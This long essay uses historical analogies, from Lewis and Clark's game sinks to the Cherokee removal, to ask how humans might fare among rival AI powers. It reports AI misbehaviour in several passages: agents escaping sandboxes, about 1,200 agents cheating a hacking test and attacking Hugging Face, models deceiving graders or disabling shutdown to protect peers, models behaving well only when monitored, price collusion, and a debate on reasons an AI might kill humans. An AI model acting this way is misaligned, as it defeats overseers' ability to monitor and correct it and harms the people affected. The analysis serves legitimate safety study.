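Lewis and Clark led an American expedition to the Pacific and back from 1804 to 1806, living largely by hunting. On the way home, Clark noted that wild animals were most plentiful in the country between nations at war. Paul Martin and Christine Szuter used the expedition's journals to argue that he was right in *War Zones and Game Sinks in Lewis and Clark's West* (1999). Lyman and Wolverton reprint a short version of Martin and Szuter's count of the large animals the party killed in *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States* (2002).

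| Area and season | Days | Animals killed | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Missouri, spring and summer 1805 | 80 | 193 | 2.4 |
| Columbia River, autumn 1805 | 50 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Columbia River, spring 1806 | 50 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Yellowstone and upper Missouri, summer 1806 | 50 | 318 | 6.4 |

Martin and Szuter attributed the difference in game to war. On the plains of what is now Montana, which they called a war zone, hunters risked meeting an enemy party, so they did not hunt year-round and game was abundant. West of the Rockies, people hunted in every season and game was scarce. About twenty years later, trappers estimated that there were 10,000 bison in one western valley, in an area where the expedition had found none. Martin and Szuter thought the war zone had spread there in the meantime.

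Lyman and Wolverton accept that there was more game in the east but doubt that hunting was the main reason. When they recounted the kills by smaller stretches of the route, they found wide variation within both areas and no sharp border between them. Some high counts came from days when the party had stopped to stock up on meat. The winter of 1880–81 killed an estimated 83% of the cattle in one valley, which counts against Martin and Szuter's argument that the western land could have fed large herds because cattle later did well there without winter feed. Bones from archaeological sites in south-eastern Washington suggest that bison and elk were never abundant there in the past 10,000 years, and that bison numbers rose and fell with the climate.

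These objections weaken Martin and Szuter's account of the empty west more than their account of the war zone, for which Lyman and Wolverton did not compile similar bone evidence. Laliberte and Ripple (2003), in *Wildlife Encounters by Lewis and Clark*, used the same journals and found fewer large mammals where more people lived. That supports a link between people and scarce game, but it doesn't show that war kept people away. Some writers doubt that war did, since peoples who lived on bison had to follow the herds even into enemy country.

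In 1965 the anthropologist Harold Hickerson, from whom Martin and Szuter took the idea of a buffer zone, described a case that is better evidence because the war stopped while the land stayed the same. Deer were plentiful in the upper Mississippi valley between the Ojibwe and the Sioux while the two peoples fought. During one long truce, hunters moved in, the deer ran out and famine followed.

### When can a power safely enter?

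The beaver of the Snake River country and the deer of the Mississippi both lived on contested land, but they differed mainly in the risk to hunters. Ogden's trappers faced raids and lost some men, but they could usually bring out enough pelts to make the trip worthwhile. Deer hunters risked a fight with a war party for an animal that was seldom worth it.

Suppose a hunter gains 10 if he brings home his prey and loses 100 if an enemy captures him. On average, he gains from the trip only if his chance of capture is below about 9%. An AI power that sends a machine worth 5 instead gains on average as long as the chance is below about 67%. AI powers with cheap, replaceable machines would therefore enter many places that human hunters would avoid. Refuges would form mainly where entry could provoke an attack on something the power could not easily replace, such as its main data centres.

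Even where entry is safe, a power may leave some of the resource for later. The Company had reason to do so at Churchill because no rival was likely to take the beaver it spared and they would breed. The second reason might not apply to humans. An AI power that wanted people's work would gain by keeping some of them alive and healthy, but one that wanted the ground under a city would gain nothing by waiting for the inhabitants to multiply.

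### Animals in wartime

A commenter on an essay about AI takeover said that human wars might eventually benefit some animals, but that humans would still hold most of the power to shape the world. Fish in the North Sea benefited in this way during the Second World War, though they had no influence on when their protection began or ended. Mines and submarines kept most fishing boats away, and the fish multiplied. When the boats returned in 1945, catches were excellent, but they did not stay that way.

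Other wars have been much worse for animals. Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle (2018) studied large plant-eating mammals in Africa's protected areas between 1946 and 2010 and found that populations declined more where armed conflict was more frequent. War brought soldiers and hungry civilians with guns into many parks to hunt for meat, and there were few rangers to stop them. In the North Sea, by contrast, war created a refuge by keeping fishing boats out. A war between AI powers could either shelter humans or expose them to more harm. It could also kill them by accident, since machines can fight where there is no clean water, food or heating.

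### Horses after the tractor

Humans could also lose protection if everyone stopped competing for them. This happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by almost nine-tenths as tractors replaced them. According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a tractor could halve the running costs of some field work. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of animals slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equalled about 40% of the drop in the horse and mule population.

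An idle horse also took up land. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, the cropland that fed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and farmers could use it for other things once the animals were gone. Humans take up far more, since farming covers nearly half of the world's habitable land. An AI power with other uses for that land would have to give up much of it to keep idle people fed.

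Horses later made a partial recovery. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, puts their number at about ten million after fifty years of growing interest in equestrian activities. Owners now kept horses for enjoyment rather than out of need, and AIs might keep humans for a similar reason. But owners still decided how many horses to breed, where they lived and when they died, as they had in 1920. A large and well-fed human population would not show that humans governed themselves, or that the AI powers had protected the people alive at the start, because an owner can maintain a herd by replacing its members.

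### Three reasons to remove humans

Beaver and horses were at least worth something to the people who decided their fate, whereas humans might just be in the way of AI systems. On Twitter, D'Angelo asked Yudkowsky why an AI would want to exterminate humans by default, and Yudkowsky gave three reasons.

His first was that humans might build another superintelligence, which would compete with the AI for resources. D'Angelo thought it would be much easier to stop humans from doing that than to kill them all. Another participant, David Xu, replied that with a large enough gap in power, the easiest way to stop an opponent is to make it "stop existing entirely". D'Angelo answered that humans are not a single opponent, and compared them to the ants outside his house. Xu's point is weakened by the fact that a wider gap in power makes humans easier to guard as well as easier to kill. But guarding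 them would take effort for as long as they lived and might fail, while killing them would only have to be done once. Rival AI powers could also easily agree to keep out a newcomer, since they would share an interest in doing so.

The second reason was that an AI's projects might destroy the human habitat. For example, it might build many fusion plants and boil the oceans to carry away heat from an early burst of computing. D'Angelo replied that an AI with that much power could probably preserve humanity easily. Xu said getting rid of humans would be even easier. D'Angelo objected that this assumed the AI placed no value on them, which he thought unlikely.

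Yudkowsky did not think people would keep their homes just because an AI cared slightly about human happiness. Such an AI could copy people's minds as it killed their bodies, run the copies on a computer the size of a basketball, give them a million years of happy life in a few days, and then reuse the computer. He added that nobody knows how to build an AI that would prefer even this to all its other options.

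D'Angelo's reply works better for one AI than for several. Suppose ten AI powers can each gain 1 from a project that does a tenth of the damage needed to make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Each power cares enough about humans to count an uninhabitable Earth as a loss of 5. A power that goes ahead gains 1 and loses only 0.5 from the damage it does itself, so all ten go ahead, and each ends up 4 worse off than if none had. The beaver hunters had a similar problem, since another hunter could take any beaver that one spared.

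Yudkowsky's third reason was that an AI might have a use for the atoms in human bodies. D'Angelo doubted that atoms would be scarce, and Xu answered that an AI would still rather have them than not. D'Angelo replied that collecting them takes energy, which was more likely to be scarce. He is probably right about the atoms. All human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about a fifth of the steel the world makes in a year. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were scarce, an AI would have a reason to take the power supply and let people starve.

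### Predictions for a contested resource

While the AI powers were rivals, humans would lose most of what any power could safely reach, and sooner than they would under a single owner. Some people would survive in places that were too dangerous for the powers to enter or held nothing worth taking. They could govern themselves, because no power would be there to govern them. They would probably be poor, and the places where they were safe would change as the front line moved.

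A settlement would open the refuges, as the truce did for the Mississippi deer. It could also end the race to take resources before rivals do. By 1911 ships from several countries had killed so many fur seals in the North Pacific that Britain, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to ban hunting them at sea. The herds recovered, though the governments still had seals killed on land and shared the proceeds from their skins. AI powers might make a similar agreement about humans if they wanted something that only living humans could keep supplying. If they wanted only land and energy, they would have no reason to include humans in the agreement except as an obstacle to clear.

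A single winner would have no rivals, so it could take what it wanted at its own pace and would have no reason to destroy a region to keep it from others. If it cared about humans even a little, it could protect their habitat without waiting for others to do the same. If it did not, Yudkowsky's reasons would apply to it as well, and no rival would make any part of the Earth too dangerous for it to enter.

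## Where humans stand in late 2026

The five analogies describe AI powers that no human controls. In late 2026, companies own the most capable AI systems and can switch them off, so nobody can yet observe how such powers deal with one another. But we can check some of the conditions the analogies depend on, such as who has legal standing, who can stop the AI systems, how much those systems still need people, and how they treat one another and outsiders when they have a choice.

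### Title and standing

No major legal system lets an AI own property or sue in its own name. Some of these limits follow from older statutes. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, and the UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have considered or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent its governor a bill that excludes AI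 from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still in a House committee in March 2026, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Under the bill, an AI could not be a spouse, a manager or a property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop or use an AI from arguing in their defense in court that it caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

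These laws count against treating humans as outsiders today, but only for as long as human courts and police can enforce them.

The same laws weaken the argument that a shared property law would protect humans later. An AI that can own nothing has no property of its own to lose, and a statute that separates humans from all AIs draws the kind of sharp line that Grace and Assadi both thought dangerous. Legislatures can repeal these statutes, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently. But votes as lopsided as Oklahoma's suggest that repeal is a long way off.

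AIs might gain control of property without becoming legal persons. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw as its last member. The program would then control whatever the company owned. Other lawyers doubt that the law would let a company without members continue. If the law does allow it, some AIs could have a stake in property law.

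### Who can stop the systems

Legal ownership of AI systems helps humans only if they can also stop those systems. OpenAI halted some of its most important training twice in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

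In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the company's account of the tests, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

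The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training when its systems do nothing to prevent it. They are weaker evidence about a system that resisted, or one that had already spread. Stopping a training run is also much easier than withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and armies use every day.

A developer also has to know that something is wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In October, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI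 said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

None of the five positions fits people who own their AIs and can switch them off, but very few people are in that situation. OpenAI's managers decided when training stopped and restarted, and most of humanity had no say. The pauses were also short enough to put the company at little disadvantage to its rivals. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of whether a developer that can stop training would choose to.

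### People as one power among four

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers a more hopeful picture of the people who don't run AI companies. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. Each of the four has some economic, physical and official power and influences what the public knows and the stories it believes. The paper proposes institutions, based on ideas from the separation of powers and federalism, through which the four would check one another.

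In this arrangement, the people are a balancing party. This reasonably describes a democracy in 2026, where voters can replace a government and customers can abandon a company. The paper says that calling AI an actor does not make it a person, and that its proposals assume liberal democracy and a market economy.

The picture's weakness is that it counts AI as a separate power and assumes the state and enterprises keep theirs. If AI systems came to do most of the work of ministries and companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, three of the four powers might depend on AI, and the checks between them would protect the people less. The picture also treats AI as one actor, so it leaves out whether several AIs would oppose one another.

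### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies need people to build better AI, which gives those people leverage over the companies and the systems. Anthropic publishes one of the few measurements of how quickly this is changing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges such work would affect the result.

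Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The gap between the two figures is a warning against equating code with research, because writing code is only one part of research. A person who decides what to test and rejects a misleading result may write no code.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that people had still intervened in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

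There are fewer outside tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, though the failures fit OpenAI's description of an assistant that needs direction.

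For now, these figures support comparing humans to subjects whom rulers need. An AI developer whose research staff walked out would lose most of its ability to choose and judge experiments, and people also build and repair the chip factories, power stations and data centres. But the developer's need for its staff seems to be falling fastest in AI research, which produces the next generation of systems. Anthropic's figures cover only one company over six months, and they do not show how soon AI could replace workers such as electricians.

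### Twelve hundred agents

The July attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case of AI agents working together without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating it and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July while taking a test of their hacking skills, each in its own sandbox. Within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for several days on getting the scoring system to accept the cheats.

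According to METR figures collected in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the board held more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did was partly unreliable.

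The attack undermines the assumption that a developer can create a balance among copies of its own system by isolating each copy. It doesn't show whether rival AIs can agree, because all the agents came from one developer and were trying to pass the same test. They had none of the conflicts of interest that Britain and France had to settle over Siam.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the analogy with a contested resource a little better. The agents attacked it because it was useful to what they were doing, not because they had a quarrel with it, much as an AI might take a power station for its electricity. This is weak evidence about AI powers, because the agents were taking a test in which the task was to break into computers, and about 500 of those on the board apparently did not join the attack.

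### Do AI systems protect one another?

Rival AIs might also side with one another against humans without making a deal, if training had left them with a preference for other AIs. In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested whether language models would protect another AI agent from being shut down, a behaviour they called peer preservation.

In one scenario, a model had to grade another agent's answers, which were bad enough that an honest grade would have the agent shut down. In another, the model had to clear a server that held the other agent's files. Records of earlier work gave the other agent a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a good partner, 5.2 for a middling one and 2.1 for a bad one. Some models raised the grade, disabled the shutdown or moved the files to safety, and they tended to do this more for better partners. Others openly refused the task. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer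 scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

The researchers suggested two explanations: a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An aversion to harm might extend to humans, but solidarity among AIs would exclude them.

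A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tried to separate the two. It first repeated the original experiment on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of partner. Most trends went in the same direction as before, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

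This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that these models already treat humans as outsiders. With 50 runs in each group and rates near one half, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of less than about 20 percentage points. The models also didn't have to choose between saving an AI and saving a person, the choice that would matter most in a conflict. Protecting a human in this experiment meant deceiving the other humans who had asked for an honest grade.

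It is unclear whether the behaviour will fade. In one family of models, the replication found less of it in larger models, though the decline was uneven. In a small model from another family, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct barely changed over three stages of training (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but copying files fell from 9.1% to 2.8% and behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Prompts may also matter. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models protecting themselves to instructions that stressed how important their goal was, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language.

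### A preference for machine-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to favouritism. The method comes from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive matching applications under different names. The researchers had models choose between paired descriptions of consumer products, academic papers or films, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, the researchers showed them each pair in both orders.

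The models generally preferred the machine-written version. The effect was largest for products, where GPT-4 chose descriptions written by GPT-4 about nine times in ten. To check whether the machine-written text was simply better, the researchers also asked 13 people to choose. They picked the machine-written product descriptions just over a third of the time, but 13 people are too few to establish what people in general prefer.

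If AI systems came to choose suppliers or job applicants, a bias of this kind could exclude people unintentionally. That would resemble exclusion from a society of states, where outsiders lost by failing to meet the members' standards. But the models favoured a style of writing, regardless of who would get the money, and anyone can have an AI rewrite an advertisement. The losers would be people without a good AI to write for them, so the finding fits the client analogy at least as well, and it agrees with the experiments in which people with weaker agents got worse deals. The models in the study are also several generations old.

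### Sellers that stop competing

Pricing experiments come closest to testing whether competing AIs would cooperate at someone else's expense. Two shops that undercut each other both earn low profits, but if both keep prices high, they earn more and their customers pay more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. To measure the result, the economists compared the sellers' profit *π* with the profit *π*ᶜ they would make under full competition and the profit *π*ᵐ they would make as a perfect cartel:

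Δ = (*π* − *π*ᶜ) / (*π*ᵐ − *π*ᶜ)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If competition would have earned them 10 and a cartel 20, they would have earned between 17 and 19.

The programs had also learned to enforce the high price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, so neither could gain much by undercutting the other. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which few real markets would allow.

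Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told sellers running on GPT-4 to seek high long-run profits. Within a few hundred rounds, the sellers were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above it they charged. The models' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war.

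Models can also propose such a deal openly. The company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had written to its competitors to suggest that they all charge the same prices, and that the competitors then raised their prices. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted the software, but did not rise if only one did. The economists had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

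These results favour the analogies in which powers reach a settlement without consulting the third party it affects, as Britain and France did over Siam. They also count against the hope that rivalry would keep AI systems from colluding, since the sellers were set to compete and still stopped competing, without reading each other's code or signing anything. But setting petrol prices is very different from dividing the world. The sellers faced the same simple choice repeatedly, could see each other's prices, and risked very little by trying to cooperate. AI powers dividing human possessions might have to settle the matter once, with no second round in which to punish a cheat.

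The proceeds also went to the sellers' human owners, who had asked for profit. In that respect the owners resemble clients whose patrons have made a deal that happens to suit them, while the customers had no part in it. Customers in 2026 can still vote for lawmakers, a remedy the Siamese provinces lacked. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws* reports that Ohio is considering a ban on using AI to coordinate retail prices and rents among competitors.

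## How a party moves from one position to another

The legal authority humans hold over AI systems in 2026 could outlast their actual control. Treaties, titles and court rulings usually date from a time when a party was strong, and they remain formally valid after it has become weak. The Cherokees and the Mughal emperors both had more legal standing than power for decades. Both passed through several of the five positions, which suggests the positions can be stages in one party's decline.

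### The Cherokees

During the American Revolution, the Cherokees could still choose between two sides. They fought for Britain, while the Continental Congress, the rebels' government, tried anxiously to win over native nations or keep them neutral. In his later opinion in *Worcester v. Georgia*, reprinted by Teaching American History, Chief Justice Marshall thought that Congress took "a higher tone" after the war because it needed peace less urgently. The Treaty of Hopewell of 1785 announced that the United States *gave* peace to the Cherokees, and it placed them under the protection of the United States and no other power, so they gave up the right to seek a second patron.

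The Treaty of Holston of 1791 dropped the earlier lofty language and guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land. The Cherokees still had warriors, and the new United States could not sustain many wars. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the government would rather send troops against settlers who intruded on native land than fight a native nation for the settlers' sake.

But in 1802 the United States promised the same land to Georgia. In return for Georgia's western claims, it agreed to end native title inside the state once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The Cherokees recounted what followed in a complaint summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*. In 1808 the president offered western land to those who wanted to keep hunting, and promised help to those who stayed to farm. The Cherokees ceded more land in 1817 and 1819 and then resolved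 to cede no more. In 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on the American one.

By then they had far less power to enforce their treaties. Britain had stopped supporting native nations after 1815, and Spain had given up Florida. Georgia's population had grown from about 83,000 in 1790 to more than 500,000 by 1830, when perhaps 16,000 Cherokees lived in the east.

Georgia took advantage of this by passing laws in 1828 and 1829 that divided the Cherokee country among its own counties, annulled Cherokee law and barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. According to the complaint, Presidents Monroe and Adams had refused to use force against the Cherokees or let Georgia use it. President Andrew Jackson's government answered that he had no power to protect them from Georgia's laws.

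The Cherokees sued Georgia as a foreign state, but in 1831 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case because it considered native peoples "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. Chief Justice Marshall also doubted that a court should restrain Georgia's physical force, because he thought doing so "savors too much of the exercise of political power".

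A year later the Cherokees won. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labour for living among them without a state licence, and the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Marshall also narrowed the rule of discovery from the M'Intosh case, writing that it settled competition among the Europeans who had agreed to it and could not cancel the rights of peoples who had not.

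The ruling changed almost nothing for the Cherokees. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* quotes Jackson telling a general that the decision "has fell still born". Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, when he accepted a pardon. In 1835 a dissident faction signed a treaty at New Echota that gave up the whole eastern homeland, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote over the protests of the Cherokee government. In 1838 the army rounded up most of the Cherokees and began marching them to what is now Oklahoma. The last groups arrived in 1839. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died.

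By about 1815 the Cherokees had lost their real strength but kept their formal standing. That standing ended in practice when the president would not use force to defend it. No other power could defend it in his place, and he had little reason to oppose voters who wanted the land.

### What the broken promise cost

Other accounts give only limited support to Assadi's view that the removal made other tribes lose trust in the United States. He blames Jackson for abandoning Jefferson's farming policy, though he told Filan that he was no expert on this history.

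Native nations distrusted the United States long before the removal. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, the United States' failure to honour treaties had driven the Cherokees, the Haudenosaunee and several other nations into an alliance by 1786. The promise to Georgia was made in 1802, during Jefferson's presidency, so Jefferson and Jackson differed less about who should end up with the land than about how to get it.

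The terms that native nations could obtain had also worsened before the removal. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used computer analysis to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and agreements made between 1784 and 1911, and ranked them by harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. Spirling found little sign that a major legal change in 1871, when presidents lost the right to negotiate such treaties, made much difference. His data measure terms rather than trust, but they suggest that the balance of strength mattered more than any one betrayal.

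Other nations kept signing treaties for thirty years after the removal. American Indian's *1871* counts about 368 ratified treaties between 1778 and 1868. Many of the later signers probably had no faith in the promises. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes treaties after 1812 as a way to acquire land, often through fraud or duress, from people who rarely had any option but to sell.

One pattern does fit Assadi's view. Treaties with native nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, according to the economists Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994), as relayed in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Loss of trust after the removal could explain the change, but the economists attribute it to the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s, which meant settlers no longer had to do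 most of the fighting. The timing fits both explanations, and both may be partly true. Even if distrust made the wars costlier, the United States still got most of the land. An AI power would similarly have little reason to protect its reputation once it could take what it wanted without anyone's agreement.

Filan concluded instead from the Cherokee case that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. Assadi agreed that a breach could start a "chain reaction". Events in the South support this. Within little more than a year of Georgia's first law, Alabama and Mississippi had passed similar laws against the native nations within their borders. During the 1830s the United States also removed most of the Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles. The Cherokees later lost most of their new land in the west.

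It is hard to tell how much each breach contributed to the next, because demand for land was growing everywhere and could have caused each of them separately. The breaches also affected only the targeted group. Georgia distributed the Cherokee land to white citizens, who had no reason to fear that the state would take it back on the same grounds. Owners outside the targeted class had been just as safe when Henry VIII seized the monasteries. Assadi's argument depends on seizures of human property making AIs feel less secure, but if AIs followed this pattern, one seizure could make the next easier without having that effect.

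### The emperor and the Company

The Mughal emperor kept his standing for much longer because the newcomers found it useful. The English East India Company had long traded in India with the emperors' permission. By the mid-eighteenth century, many provincial rulers ignored the emperor's orders but still wanted titles from him.

In 1764 the East India Company's army defeated the forces of Emperor Shah Alam II and his allies at Buxar. On 12 August 1765 the emperor appointed the Company *diwan*, or revenue administrator, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to *Bengal, acquisition of*. Banglapedia describes the grant as a decree issued on application, so the Company was formally a petitioner even though it had won the battle.

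Four days later the Company made peace with the ruler of Awadh, one of the emperor's allies. The emperor did not sign the agreement, which is reproduced in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*. It left him some land around Kora and Allahabad "for the support of his dignity and expences". The Company relied on the emperor's grants only when they helped it, and the agreement returned Benares to the ruler of Awadh even though the emperor had granted it to the Company.

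The East India Company also promised the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II 2.6 million rupees a year in return for the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani* notes that the Company used those revenues to finance its trade and its armies. The emperor's grant therefore helped make the Company stronger than any patron he might later turn to. When he moved to Delhi in 1771 under the protection of the Marathas, the Company's rivals, it stopped paying him.

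In 1803 the East India Company captured Delhi from the Marathas, partly because its governor-general feared that France might use the Mughal emperor. The emperor became a British pensioner. The Company struck coins in the emperors' names until 1835, but as its rivals disappeared it cut back the ceremonies that treated the emperors as sovereigns. By 1856 British officials had decided that the royal title would end with the death of Bahadur Shah II.

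In May 1857 Indian soldiers who had mutinied against the East India Company rode to Delhi and asked the Mughal emperor Bahadur Shah, then 81, to lead them. People across northern India still respected his name. The British retook the city in September, tried him for rebellion and sent him into exile in Burma. The historian F. W. Buckler argued in *The Political Theory of the Indian Mutiny* (1922) that the Company had legally been the emperor's vassal, which would make the Company the rebel. Other historians disputed this, and no court in 1858 could have ruled for the emperor and enforced its ruling.

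The British also stopped honouring Shah Alam's decree and the treaties, which they had once relied on. The Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870* contains a denial that these gave the family of the Nawab of Bengal, the province's nominal ruler, any claim on the government.

By Buxar at the latest, the emperor had lost his power but kept his standing. That standing survived for more than ninety years because it was useful to the Company and cost little to maintain, and it ended after the rebels treated it as real authority. Humans who kept a ceremonial authority over AI powers might likewise be safe until a rival tried to give that authority real force.

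### What moves a party along

| Party and date | Position | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokees, 1776 | Ally worth courting | Britain and its colonies were at war |
| Cherokees, 1791 | Recognised nation with one protector | Britain had lost |
| Cherokees, 1831 | Wards under American law | They had no foreign ally, and Georgia had outgrown them |
| Cherokees, 1838 | Occupants of land that others wanted | The president had declined to enforce the Court's ruling |
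| Emperor, 1765 | Client who supplied legitimacy | The Company had won at Buxar |
| Emperor, 1803 | Pensioner with no other patron | The Company had taken Delhi |
| Emperor, 1858 | Prisoner | Rebels had used his name |

Both parties lost their standing after they had lost every other power that could protect them or make use of them. From then on, their treatment depended on what one stronger party wanted. Legal status was a poor guide to how they would be treated, since the Cherokees won their best ruling six years before the army came to remove them. Better indicators for humans would be whether they could still turn to another AI power and whether those who enforced their rights still needed anything from them.

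Legal standing can regain some of its value. In the later twentieth century, the Supreme Court revived Marshall's view of Native sovereignty, and the New Georgia Encyclopedia calls the Worcester decision the Native nations' most powerful weapon against state and local encroachment. The revival helped the descendants of the people Georgia had driven out, but it depended on the government now being willing to obey the courts.

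### Starting as the sovereign

With AI, humans begin as the recognised sovereigns, which reverses the colonial starting point. The emperor's case is closer to this than the Cherokees', since the Company began as a petitioner under his law and rose through permissions he granted. A government that let an AI system collect its taxes, and then lived on whatever the system passed on, would be in much the same position as the emperor.

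Developers in 2026 are in a stronger position than the emperor was, because they can still stop their systems. When he made the grant, the Company had already beaten him in battle, and his control of the provinces had collapsed decades before. But the Company always needed Indian soldiers, clerks and farmers, while AI powers might eventually need no humans at all, and they might reach that point in much less than ninety years.

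### Gradual integration and sudden encounter

In the sudden encounter that Assadi compares to Tasmania, the AIs would have no contracts with humans and no stake in human law, so humans would start as outsiders or obstacles. If AIs joined the economy gradually, he thinks humans would be more likely to live under the same law as the AIs.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Assadi argues that AIs show a similar tendency, but that their skills go together in different combinations, which gives him a reason to expect the gradual version. Writing in January 2026, he noted that the best models beat almost all employees of leading technology companies at competitive programming, yet could not fully replace junior developers and struggled to book flights. Some of these examples may date quickly, but the argument only requires that AIs gain different abilities at different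 times. They would then spend a long time between being too primitive for the economy and being too advanced to need it. During that time they would work with humans under human property law, and they would be left with a version of that law after human labour became obsolete.

The East India Company's history shows a weakness in this argument. The Company traded under Mughal authority for about 150 years before 1765, and afterwards it kept much of the Mughal tax system and used Persian in its courts until the 1830s. The institutions survived, but they now served the Company. A long period of integration could similarly preserve human property law without preserving humans' place in it.

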